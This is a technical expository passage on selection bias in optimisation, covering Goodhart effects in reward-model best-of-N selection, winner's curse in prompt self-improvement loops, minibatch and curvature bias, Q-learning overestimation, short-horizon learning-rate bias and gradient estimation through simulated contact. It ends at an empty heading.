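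Usually some options really are better than others. Suppose quality and noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is their sum, which has variance 2. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Quality and noise contribute equally to a high score, so the winner's quality averages only about 1.09. Choosing by score still helps, because a random option has an average quality of 0. With 1,000 options, the winner's average quality rises to 2.29 and its average score to 4.58, so the gap between them grows from 1.09 to 2.29 even though the noise has the same variance.

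Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality X and noise Z are independent and normal with mean zero, then

E[X | score] = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law in which selecting on a noisy score also selects noise.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score by this factor before using it. If every score is equally noisy, shrinking corrects the expectation without changing the choice. If some scores are noisier than others, it can also change the choice. With Var(X) = 1, a score of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1, while a score of 3 with noise variance 9 shrinks to 0.3, so the lower score is now chosen. The remedy requires a reasonable estimate of how much the true values vary.

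Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. When the loop reused the same 16 questions, the final score on them exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The gain measured on 16 validation questions exceeded the true gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 points for MIPROv2, two published prompt optimisers.

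Keeping only apparent improvements makes the bias worse when most changes are harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of changes helped. If a change truly lowers performance by e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages about 0.53e, which overstates its true effect by 1.53e.

The stricter acceptance tests that Hu and Tang tried did not beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. One possible reason is that the current instruction's own lucky score already makes it harder to replace. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

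### When more selection does harm

With independent normal noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so more selection never hurts. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described a worse problem: statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the form that applies depends on how heavy-tailed the noise is.

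For example, suppose an option is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its score is that value plus noise that averages zero. The table gives the probability that the option is worth 1, given its score, for three kinds of noise: normal with variance 1, Laplace with scale 1, and Student-t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
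| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

A good option needs one unit less error in its favour than a bad option to reach the same score. Under normal noise, this advantage matters more as the score rises, because each further unit of error is much rarer than the last. Under Laplace noise, a good option is always e (about 2.7) times as likely as a bad one to reach a high score. Under Student-t noise, an error of 20 is hardly rarer than an error of 19, so a very high score is almost no evidence that the option is good.

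Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. They assume that quality is bounded and independent of the noise. As N grows, the expected quality of the chosen answer approaches the maximum under normal noise and levels off under Laplace noise. Under heavy-tailed noise it returns to the expected quality of a random answer, so if selection helps at all, some finite N is best.

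Choosing the option with the highest score can do even worse than choosing at random if bad options have noisier scores. Suppose half the options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. The scores are unbiased, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 for good options and 3 for bad ones. A bad option is then more than 30,000 times as likely as a good one to score above 6, so a wide enough search nearly always returns a bad option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an extreme version in which true value falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, and differs only in the thickness of its tail.

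The evidence on real scores is mixed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings of text. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against smaller ones. The large model's score rose and then fell, which independent normal noise cannot produce.

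Gui and colleagues found few such declines in public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all were in code generation. But these data had only 32 answers per prompt, and a flaw confined to the top 1% of scores has little effect until N is around 100. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy never clearly declined when the reward models were given both question and answer. When one of them was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256.

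Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. Gui and colleagues' results partly counter the first claim. Gui and colleagues chose a cap on N using one half of the data, and the cap improved results on the other half where the top scores had looked unreliable. But their method needs answers already known to be right or wrong, and it cannot rule out a decline at values of N larger than those in the data.

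### Progress on the minibatch that chose the step

An SGD step is also a choice made from a noisy sample. The loss on the current minibatch has gradient ĝ, so a step of −ηĝ lowers that loss by about η|ĝ|². By the squared-gradient identity, this averages

η(|g|² + tr(Σ)/B).

The true loss falls by about ηg·ĝ, which averages only η|g|². If |g|² = 1, tr(Σ) = 1,000 and B = 100, the minibatch loss falls by 11η and the true loss by η, so progress measured on the minibatch is eleven times the true progress. The direction ĝ is the steepest for this minibatch, and most of that steepness is specific to its examples. At an exact minimum of the true loss, the minibatch loss would still fall by 10η, although the true loss cannot fall.

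Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, derives a formula for measuring the loss on any set of examples. Let A be the number of examples in that set and C the number it shares with the minibatch. The average fall in loss is then

η(|g|² + tr(Σ) × C/(AB)).

In the example above, a fresh minibatch gives the correct value, η. Another batch of 100 that shares half its examples with the original gives 6η. A training set of 100,000 examples that includes the minibatch gives 1.01η, an overstatement of only 1%.

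The formula also gives a simple account of overfitting. If each step uses the whole training set of N examples, it lowers the training loss by about η tr(Σ)/N more than it lowers the test loss. Roberts then compares two such steps with two SGD steps, each on a separate half of the data. To leading order, splitting the data acts like adding a quarter of this per-step gap to the loss, which penalises gradient noise as the terms described earlier do.

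Roberts notes that the mean and covariance of the gradient are easy to measure, but reports no measurements. The formula is less complete late in training, when the average gradients on training and test data differ. The formula is therefore a sound guide to the direction of the error in one step, but Roberts does not establish how large the gap becomes over a real training run.

### Step sizes that depend on the sampled loss

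Some optimisers also use the minibatch to set the step size. The stochastic Polyak step size is

(fᵢ(x) − fᵢ*) / (c|∇fᵢ(x)|²),

where fᵢ is the loss on the sampled example or minibatch, fᵢ* is the lowest value that loss can take and c is a constant. In practice there is also an upper limit on the step. The method works well when one setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every example. Orvieto, Lacoste-Julien and Loizou (2022), in *Dynamics of SGD with Stochastic Polyak Stepsizes*, show that it can otherwise settle in the wrong place.

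Their counterexample has two losses, a₁(x − 1)²/2 and a₂(x + 1)²/2, which the optimiser samples equally often. Take a₁ = 9 and a₂ = 1. The average loss has its minimum at

x = (a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂) = 0.8.

| | Steep loss, a₁ = 9 | Shallow loss, a₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9(x − 1) | x + 1 |
| Polyak step size | 1/(18c) | 1/(2c) |
| Amount subtracted from x | (x − 1)/(2c) | (x + 1)/(2c) |

The step size divides out the curvature, so the steep loss no longer has more influence on the update than the shallow one. On average the update subtracts x/(2c), which is zero only at x = 0. The average loss is 2.5 at x = 0, compared with 0.9 at its minimum.

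The cause is a correlation between the step size and the gradient. At x = 0.8 the two possible gradients are −1.8 and +1.8, which average to zero. But the step size is nine times as large when the gradient is +1.8, so x moves down by 0.4/c on average. An unbiased gradient guarantees the right average update only if the step size is uncorrelated with it. Shrinking all the steps over time, for example by letting c grow as √k at step k, slows this movement but does not change where it stops.

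Orvieto and colleagues' corrected method, DecSPS, uses

γₖ = (1/cₖ) × min{(fᵢ(x) − ℓᵢ)/|∇fᵢ(x)|², cₖ₋₁γₖ₋₁},

where γₖ is the step size, cₖ typically grows as √k and ℓᵢ is any lower bound on the loss, such as zero. Apart from the factor 1/cₖ, the step size is the smallest ratio so far. In the example, the ratio is 1/18 for the steep loss and 1/2 for the shallow one. Once the optimiser has sampled the steep loss, the minimum stays at 1/18 or below whichever loss comes next. The step size and the gradient are then uncorrelated, and x converges to 0.8.

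For smooth convex losses, the expected excess loss of DecSPS's averaged parameters shrinks as 1/√K after K steps if the parameters stay bounded or every loss is strongly convex. However, the steepest example can limit the step size for all the others. On three small classification problems, DecSPS roughly matched carefully tuned SGD, though it also needed tuning when the penalty on large weights was weak.

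Another way to remove the correlation is to compute the step size on one example and the gradient on another. But a large step size that suits one example's shallow loss could then multiply the other example's steep gradient, which makes the updates less stable.

### Curvature measured on one minibatch

Second-order optimisers use a gradient and a Hessian to build a quadratic approximation of the loss near the current parameters, then move towards the quadratic's minimum. Minibatch estimates of the gradient and Hessian are unbiased, but Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) show in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* that the resulting quadratic is misleading in the directions that matter most.

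If two examples have losses x² and y², their average loss has curvature 1 in every direction. A quadratic built from the x² example alone has its highest curvature along x, where its curvature is 2. This is twice the true value because the other example has curvature 0 in that direction. The two Hessians average to the exact Hessian of the full loss, but the curvature is overestimated when the same sample is used both to choose the direction of highest curvature and to measure the curvature along it. With ten examples, each curved only along its own axis, the overestimate would be tenfold.

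Tatzel and colleagues found an error of about that size in a convolutional network fully trained on CIFAR-100. For each minibatch of 512 images, they found the 100 directions of highest curvature. Measuring the curvature along those directions on the same minibatch overstated it by roughly a factor of ten, while measuring it on other minibatches gave values close to those for the full dataset. Different minibatches had similar curvatures but in different directions, as in the example with x² and y². The bias was smaller for larger minibatches and larger for deeper or wider networks.

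The slopes were wrong too. The method of conjugate gradients minimises a quadratic by moving along a series of directions, and the step along each one is the slope divided by the curvature. For most of the first ten directions, the slope measured on other minibatches had the opposite sign, so the step went the wrong way. The overstated curvature happened to limit the damage by shortening the steps.

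The proposed correction uses one minibatch to choose the directions and another to measure the slope and curvature along them. Using separate minibatches for the gradient and the Hessian is not enough, because the Hessian minibatch would still be used both to choose the high-curvature directions and to measure their curvature.

The corrected method, with two minibatches of 512, used about as much computation as the standard method with one minibatch of 1,024. Over 30 steps and five repeats, the standard method improved quickly and then diverged, while the corrected one remained stable. The standard method's best result was slightly better, probably because it had chosen its directions from twice as much data, but stopping it at that point would require a separate measure of progress. Both methods started from an already trained network, so the comparison does not show how much the correction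 would help over a whole training run.

The same bias affects the Laplace approximation, a method of estimating a network's uncertainty that treats high curvature as a sign that the data determine a parameter precisely. Computing the approximation from a single minibatch makes the network look too certain. The two-minibatch correction came close to the result for the full training set.

### Maxima in Q-learning

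Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total reward that will follow, with later rewards discounted. It updates an estimate using the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It does not know which action is best, so it uses the maximum of its current estimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, that maximum averages 1.54.

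A decision tree has the same problem. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, describes how picking the option with the best estimate at each branch and then averaging those estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. Q-learning takes the maximum of its estimates at every step, so the errors can build up. If the maximum overstates the next value by 0.1 each time and the discount factor is 0.99, the total bias approaches 0.99 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9. An equal bias for every action would not change which action looks best, but the bias tends to be larger for actions with noisier estimates.

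In small problems with suitably shrinking step sizes and enough experience of every action, the noise averages out and Q-learning converges to the right values, but with neural networks the errors can persist. The problem is worse when the system learns from a fixed dataset, because it cannot try an overvalued action and find out that it is worse than estimated.

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates from separate experience and uses one to choose the best action and the other to estimate that action's value, so the noise that made the action look best doesn't affect its estimated value. The next table compares the methods for two actions when each half of the data gives estimates with standard deviation 1. The single estimator pools both halves and takes the maximum.

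| True values | True maximum | Single estimator | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.76 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

The double estimator is biased downwards because it sometimes chooses the worse action. In the middle row it chooses correctly 76% of the time, so it averages 0.76. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on online experiments, distinguishes between how far the winner's estimate is from the winner's own true value and how far it is from the best option's true value. The double estimator is unbiased for the value of the chosen action, but Q-learning needs the value of the best action.

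No method can remove the bias in every case. With normal noise and a fixed amount of data, any estimator's average changes smoothly as the true values change. The larger of two true values has a kink where they are equal, so the two can't match everywhere.

Practical methods therefore trade one bias for another. A common version for neural networks, double DQN, chooses the action with the current network and estimates its value with an older copy. The two networks share most of their training, so their errors are correlated and some overestimation can remain. TD3, a method for continuous control introduced in 2018, trains two value networks and uses the smaller of their estimates. This tends to underestimate values, which is usually less harmful than overestimating them because training steers the policy towards overvalued actions and away from undervalued ones. The policy-gradient methods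 common in language-model training avoid this source of overestimation because they don't take a maximum over estimated values.

Separate data also cannot correct an error that both estimates share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on most of its data but wrong where data are sparse. Optimising over its predictions selects a treatment in the sparse region whose predicted benefit is large but whose true benefit is zero. Splitting the sample does not prevent this. Two value networks with the same design and gaps in their training data can fail in the same way.

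## Learning rates tuned over short horizons

Meta-optimisation adjusts a training setting, such as the step size, according to the loss some steps later. Repeating a full training run for every adjustment would take too much compute, so many methods measure the loss after only a few steps. Over such a short horizon, step sizes that are far too small for the full run can give the lowest expected loss. Evaluating them on fresh data does not fix this, because the bias remains even when the expected loss is calculated exactly.

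### The best single step

Take the loss ½Σhᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the distance from the minimum in direction i and hᵢ is the curvature in that direction. Each gradient estimate is hᵢxᵢ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance sᵢ². An SGD step multiplies each distance by 1 − ηhᵢ and adds noise of variance η²sᵢ², so the expected loss afterwards is

½Σhᵢ[(1 − ηhᵢ)²xᵢ² + η²sᵢ²].

Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best single step:

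η = Σhᵢ²xᵢ² / Σ(hᵢ³xᵢ² + hᵢsᵢ²).

Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a flat one. The parameters start at the minimum in the steep direction and 10 away from it in the flat one. The gradient noise has standard deviation 1 in the steep direction and 0 in the flat one. The formula gives a step size of about 0.01. Without noise it would give 100, which would reach the minimum in one step.

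With a step size of 0.01, halving the distance to the minimum in the flat direction takes about 6,900 steps. With a step size of 0.5, it takes about 140, but noise in the steep direction adds about 0.17 to the loss.

| Steps taken | Expected loss, step size 0.01 | Expected loss, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.49995 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.619 |
| 100 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
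| 1,000 | 0.412 | 0.167 |

The larger step size looks worse until step 42, but reducing it later removes most of the extra noise. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) analyses a one-dimensional version of this model in which a suitably shrinking step size brings both the remaining distance and the noise to zero. In the example above, 1,000 steps at 0.5 followed by 300 at 0.01 leave an expected loss of 0.003, while 1,300 steps at 0.01 leave 0.39.

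Recalculating the best single step every time does not help. The formula gives smaller and smaller steps as the distance along the flat direction shrinks, so halving that distance takes about 7,500 steps the first time and about 30,000 the next.

Tuning over a slightly longer horizon doesn't help much either. The best constant step size is 0.012 for a horizon of 10 steps and 0.44 for 100. For 1,000 steps it falls to 0.18, because smaller steps then have time to cover the flat direction and finish with less noise. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) notes that earlier studies of language-model training often found that the best peak learning rate falls as runs get longer.

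### Why noise and unequal curvature both matter

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) first described this effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* and named it short-horizon bias. They found that, on a quadratic, it requires both noise and unequal curvature.

If every direction has the same curvature and noise, the greedy learning rate, which minimises the loss after the next step, is also the best in the long term. The expected loss then depends only on the total squared distance from the minimum, and reducing that distance now also reduces it later, whatever step sizes follow.

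When there is no noise, choosing both the step size and the momentum greedily gives the conjugate gradient method, which reaches the lowest loss available to any gradient method at every step. Without momentum, choosing the step size greedily can fail to reach that loss, even when there is no noise. If the starting point in the example is away from the minimum in both directions, step sizes of 1 and then 100 reach the minimum exactly, but greedy step sizes generally do not.

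One-step tuning can still work well on noise-free problems. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method of this kind converges. On noise-free convex problems, a version with momentum clearly outperformed other adaptive methods that use only gradients.

Wu and colleagues also compared schedules on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with greedy choices of step size and momentum, 42.19 with the best fixed values, and 4.25 with a schedule chosen to minimise the loss at step 250. That schedule kept the step size high for about 50 steps and then reduced it. The loss in the steep directions hardly fell during those first 50 steps.

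### Experiments with neural networks

Wu and colleagues then tuned step sizes for real networks. They used far more computation on the tuning than would be practical, so that any failure would come from the short horizon and not from poor tuning.

The offline experiment repeatedly trained a small network on MNIST to tune two numbers, the initial step size and an exponent that controls how fast it decays. It tuned them for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best exponent for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best one for 20,000 steps. When both schedules ran for 20,000 steps, the one tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher. The differences in classification error were less drastic.

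In the online experiment, Wu and colleagues adjusted the step size and momentum during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a lookahead of five steps. From widely varying starting values, the step size quickly became very small and progress slowed. They also tried using a single minibatch for the whole lookahead, which removes the noise between steps, but the step size then became so large that training was unstable. This fits the earlier finding that progress measured on a minibatch overstates true progress when the step was chosen using that same minibatch.

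Short-horizon tuning can appear to work when the tuning algorithm optimises its objective poorly. Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, found that competitive results often depended on good hand-picked starting values and very slow adjustment, which kept the step size from reaching the small values that score best on the short-horizon objective. In those cases, an algorithm that optimised the objective more effectively would make training worse.

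### Longer horizons

The direct remedy is to differentiate the final loss through the whole training run. This takes a lot of computation, and the derivatives are noisy because a small early change can alter everything that follows. Micaelli and Storkey reduce the noise by using one learning rate for many consecutive steps and averaging the derivatives over them. Averaging over more steps reduces the noise further but adds bias if the best learning rate changes during those steps. On CIFAR-10, with runs of about 10,000 steps, their method reached about 10 percentage points higher test accuracy than one-step tuning. It matched the best known settings in 3 hours, compared with 60 hours for the next best method.

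Another approach keeps the short segments but corrects the gradient estimate. Evolution strategies perturb the settings at random and compare the resulting losses. If this is done separately for each short segment of training, the estimate leaves out the effect of earlier settings on the parameters at the start of the current segment. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) lets each perturbed copy continue from its own state and multiplies its loss by the sum of all its perturbations so far. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed version of the full objective, as long as the settings stay the same throughout the run. In practice they change after each segment, so some error remains, though smaller changes reduce it.

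In a repeat of the MNIST schedule problem, with runs of 5,000 steps and segments of 10 or 100 steps, the standard estimate led the optimiser to a poor region, while the corrected estimate led it to the right schedule.

An unbiased gradient does not solve every problem of short horizons. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator to train learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that compute parameter updates. Existing methods start every practice run from random parameters, so they spend too much computation on the early steps. Huang and colleagues instead restarted some runs from the point where an earlier run had reached its lowest loss. This made the gradients noisier, so they also trained the learned optimiser to imitate AdamW or Muon at first. Their best version reached a lower loss than both on GPT-2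 models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better on a model with 1.3 billion.

Short runs can also be misleading about warm-up, an initial period in which the step size rises to its peak. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) finds that good schedules for neural networks include both warm-up and later decay, whereas the best schedule for linear regression has no warm-up. Topollai and Choromanska trained language models of 60 to 350 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps. At high peak learning rates, a longer warm-up was often worse early on but better later. Their best runs used 30,000 to 50,000 warm-up steps.

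Their explanation uses a quadratic without noise. If the learning rate times the curvature, ηh, is just below 2 in the steep direction, each full-size step moves the parameter to almost the same distance on the other side of the minimum, so the error shrinks slowly. During warm-up, ηh passes through 1, where a step removes nearly all the error in that direction. A longer warm-up therefore delays progress in flat directions but leaves less error in steep ones.

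Short runs can still be informative if they show how the best setting changes with the horizon. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to results from the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warm-ups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. With these warm-ups, the loss averaged 0.0016 above the best they had tested, compared with 0.0138 for a fixed warm-up of 1,000 steps.

### Hypergradients and noisy curvature

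A hypergradient is the derivative of an outer loss, such as the loss on validation data, with respect to a setting of an inner training problem. Suppose the inner loss is ½h(θ − a)² + ½λθ², where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Its minimum is θ* = ha/(h + λ), and

dθ*/dλ = −θ*/(h + λ).

The denominator is the curvature of the inner loss, so a change in the penalty moves the minimum further when that loss is flat. With many parameters, the hypergradient is

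∂f/∂λ − (∂²g/∂λ∂θ)H⁻¹(∂f/∂θ),

where f is the outer loss, g is the inner loss and H is the Hessian of g. This formula suits settings that change the inner loss. A step size does not, so tuning one requires derivatives through the training steps themselves.

Inverting a minibatch estimate of H gives a biased result, as in the two-point example where the inverse averaged 4/3 instead of 1. The usual alternative is the Neumann series,

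H⁻¹ = (1/c)[I + (I − H/c) + (I − H/c)² + …],

where c is a constant larger than the largest curvature. If every factor uses a fresh, independent estimate of H, the average of each product equals the product of the averages. In the two-point example, the full series then averages exactly 1. If all the factors share one estimate, the average is 4/3 again. *On the Convergence of Adam-Type Algorithm for Bilevel Optimization under Unbounded Smoothness* (2025) uses independent estimates, so the only bias in its inverse comes from cutting the series short.

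The bias from truncating the series resembles short-horizon bias. With K terms, the series recovers a share 1 − (1 − h/c)ᴷ of the inverse in a direction of curvature h. For c = 2 and K = 50, this is almost 100% at curvature 1 but only 22% at curvature 0.01. Reaching 99% at the lower curvature would take about 920 terms. The two biases are similar because using K terms is equivalent to differentiating through K training steps that start at the inner minimum, a result that Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) review in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. They also show that when the inner problem has many minima, the choice of approximation can change the outer solution.

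### Skewed curvature and mirrored samples

The noise in curvature estimates can also be skewed. In a fraud-detection task, for example, the 6% of transactions that are fraudulent may supply most of the curvature. A random batch of four contains no fraud 78% of the time, so most batches underestimate the curvature and a few greatly overestimate it.

*Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (Bohne, Kazantsev et al., November 2026) studies how this skew passes through the Neumann series. It models one product as m independent factors a + δ, where δ has mean zero, variance σ² and third moment μ₃. For small noise, the product's skewness relative to its own spread is about μ₃/(σ³√m), so it falls as the product gets longer. But when a is close to 1, the absolute size of the errors in the whole series grows quickly with m. The paper's main lower bound on this growth follows from the variance alone, so it also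 applies to symmetric noise.

The standard estimate is skewed but unbiased, because it averages to the truncated series. The skew could still shift an outer optimiser such as Adam, which responds to skewed noise.

Bohne and colleagues propose the antithetic Neumann estimator. It pairs each sampled Hessian with its mirror image around a reference Hessian and averages the two resulting products. With two factors,

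½[(a + δ₁)(a + δ₂) + (a − δ₁)(a − δ₂)] = a² + δ₁δ₂.

The terms with a single δ cancel, and so do all terms with an odd number of noise factors in longer products. The cancellation is exact only if the reference equals the true Hessian. If the reference is off by R, the mirrored samples are off by 2R on average, which adds a bias that the standard estimate does not have.

In a controlled test with skewed noise, the new estimator had a skewness of 0.42, compared with 1.30 for the average of two standard estimates with about the same variance. With symmetric noise, there was no clear difference. The method also lowered the loss by 4% to 25% relative to the best existing method on four learning tasks, with 20 runs each. The largest gain was in predicting house prices with 20% of the training targets corrupted.

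The results on the four tasks are weak evidence that reducing skewness helps. Bohne and colleagues acknowledge that skewness correction alone does not explain the gains. The reference Hessian had relative errors of 6% to 199%. For most of the points they checked, the products grew with length instead of shrinking, so only added safeguards kept the estimates bounded. Midway through a house-price run, the new estimator had about 50 times the bias and 1,000 times the variance of the standard one.

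Halving the strength of the mirroring also barely changed the task results, although it raised skewness from 0.33 to 1.29 in the controlled test. Each hypergradient took about three times as long to compute, and the comparisons used equal numbers of outer steps rather than equal computing time.

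## Gradients through simulated collisions

In the fraud example, most small batches contained no fraudulent transactions, so they underestimated the curvature. Robot simulators can produce a more extreme version of this problem. When a reward depends on whether two objects collide, nearly all of the gradient can come from a few simulated runs that a typical batch does not include. The gradient estimate from that batch is then wrong, but it looks precise because its samples vary little.

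### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Let f(x) be the reward for action x. Training often adds Gaussian noise w, with standard deviation σ, to the intended action θ and maximises the average reward F(θ) = E[f(θ + w)]. The noise smooths small bumps in the reward and lets some samples escape from flat regions. It also steers the optimiser away from actions close to failure.

The first-order estimator needs a differentiable simulator, which computes how the outcome changes with the action. It averages f′(θ + w) over the sampled noise. The zeroth-order estimator needs only the rewards. It averages

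(f(θ + w) − b) · w/σ²,

where b is a baseline such as the reward without noise. This is a policy gradient, since w/σ² is the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled action with respect to θ.

On smooth problems, the first-order estimate is usually much less noisy than the zeroth-order one. Suppose the reward is the sum of 99 action coordinates. Every first-order sample gives the exact gradient, which is 1 in each coordinate. A zeroth-order sample has a variance of 100 in each coordinate, so reducing the typical error there to 0.1 requires averaging 10,000 samples.

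This advantage can disappear when the reward is steep or the run is long, because the simulator multiplies derivatives from many time steps. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) simulated a chaotic double pendulum and found that the first-order estimate became noisier than the zeroth-order estimate as the run got longer. Their bound on the zeroth-order variance grows with the number of time steps and action dimensions, but not with the steepness of the reward.

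### A jump in the reward

Suppose a throw earns a reward of 1 if the ball clears a wall, which happens when x is at least 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Let θ = 0 and σ = 0.4, so that half the throws succeed. Raising θ by 0.01 increases the share of throws that clear the wall by about 1 percentage point, so the gradient of the average reward is about 1.

The reward is flat on both sides of the jump, so f′ is 0 for every sampled throw, and the first-order estimate has mean 0 and variance 0 for any batch size. It is biased because the average of the derivatives need not equal the derivative of the average when f has a jump. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) states this as a theorem. The zeroth-order estimate has the correct mean, and its typical error is about 0.15 with 100 throws and a baseline of 0.

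### A steep ramp instead of a jump

Many simulators replace jumps with steep continuous changes, for example by modelling hard contact as a stiff spring or letting friction build up over a small range of sliding speeds. If the reward in the example rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a range of 0.001 around x = 0, the slope there is 1,000, and about one throw in 1,000 lands in that range. The derivative for a single throw is therefore 1,000 with probability of about 0.001 and 0 otherwise.

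Its mean is 1, so the first-order estimate is now unbiased. Its variance is 999, which gives the average of 100 throws a typical error of 3.2. But the errors calculated from the batches themselves are very different:

| Throws on the ramp, out of 100 | Share of batches | Estimated gradient | Typical error calculated from the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 20 or more | 14 or more |

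About 90% of batches give a gradient of exactly 0, with no sign of error. No batch gives the right answer, because the average of its 100 samples can only be a multiple of 10. It takes about 3,000 throws to have a 95% chance that at least one lands on the ramp, and about 100,000 to bring the typical error down to 0.1.

Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. An estimate has empirical bias if, with probability at least 1 − β, it falls within a distance S of a value wrong by at least Δ. Here β = 0.001, Δ = 1 and S = 0. They prove that a small β implies a large true variance. Their lower bound on the variance here is 996, close to the actual 999.

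Empirical bias is therefore variance that does not show up in the sample. Rare, very large importance weights can hide variance in the same way. As the ramp gets narrower, the true variance grows without limit. When the ramp becomes a jump, the variance drops to zero and the error becomes a true bias. A batch with no throws on the ramp looks the same as a batch from the jump.

Steepness does not always make the variance hard to detect. If most runs involve contact with a stiff spring, most samples have large and varied derivatives, so the noise is visible in the batch.

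### Mixing the estimators

Since each estimator has its own strengths, a natural approach is to combine them as αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀, where g₁ is the first-order estimate and g₀ the zeroth-order one. If both are unbiased and independent, inverse-variance weighting gives the least noisy mixture:

α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁),

where v₀ and v₁ are their variances. With the true variances of the ramp example, about 2.1 and 999, the first-order estimate would get a weight of 0.002. But in 90% of batches the sample value of v₁ is zero, so α is 1 and the mixture is 0.

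Suh and colleagues add a limit on α. The error of the mixture is at most

|g₀ − ∇F| + α|g₁ − g₀|.

Let ε be a confidence bound on the first term, and γ the largest error that the user will accept. The method sets α to the inverse-variance weight or (γ − ε)/|g₁ − g₀|, whichever is smaller. If ε is larger than γ, it sets α to 0. For example, if g₁ = 0, g₀ = 1.1, ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.6, then α is limited to 0.27, and the mixture is 0.8 instead of 0.

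The guarantee depends on ε, and the formula for ε requires a maximum size for the zeroth-order samples. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so Suh and colleagues use a guess based on the samples, which they acknowledge is not entirely rigorous.

They compared the two estimators and the mixture on several simulated tasks:

| Task | Result with the first-order estimate alone |
|---|---|
| Throw a ball as far as possible past a wall | Stalled where the reward was flat |
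| Hit a pivoting bar to transfer the most momentum | Moved past the best safe aim until the ball missed the bar |
| Push one block with another, soft contact | Better than zeroth-order |
| Push one block with another, stiff contact | Worse than zeroth-order |
| Move an object by friction | Fast at first, then worse once contact slipped off |
| Return tennis balls to a target | Missed many of the balls |

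The mixture did well on all of them. It followed the better estimator in the pushing tasks and was slightly faster than the zeroth-order estimate in the friction and tennis tasks.

In the tasks with jumps, the choice of estimator affected where training ended as well as its speed. In the bar task, following the derivative of each successful hit moved the aim closer to the edge, but none of the derivatives reflected the growing share of misses. Suh and colleagues suggested that this might explain why zeroth-order reinforcement learning had solved physical tasks on which first-order methods struggled.

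### Is hidden bias the main obstacle?

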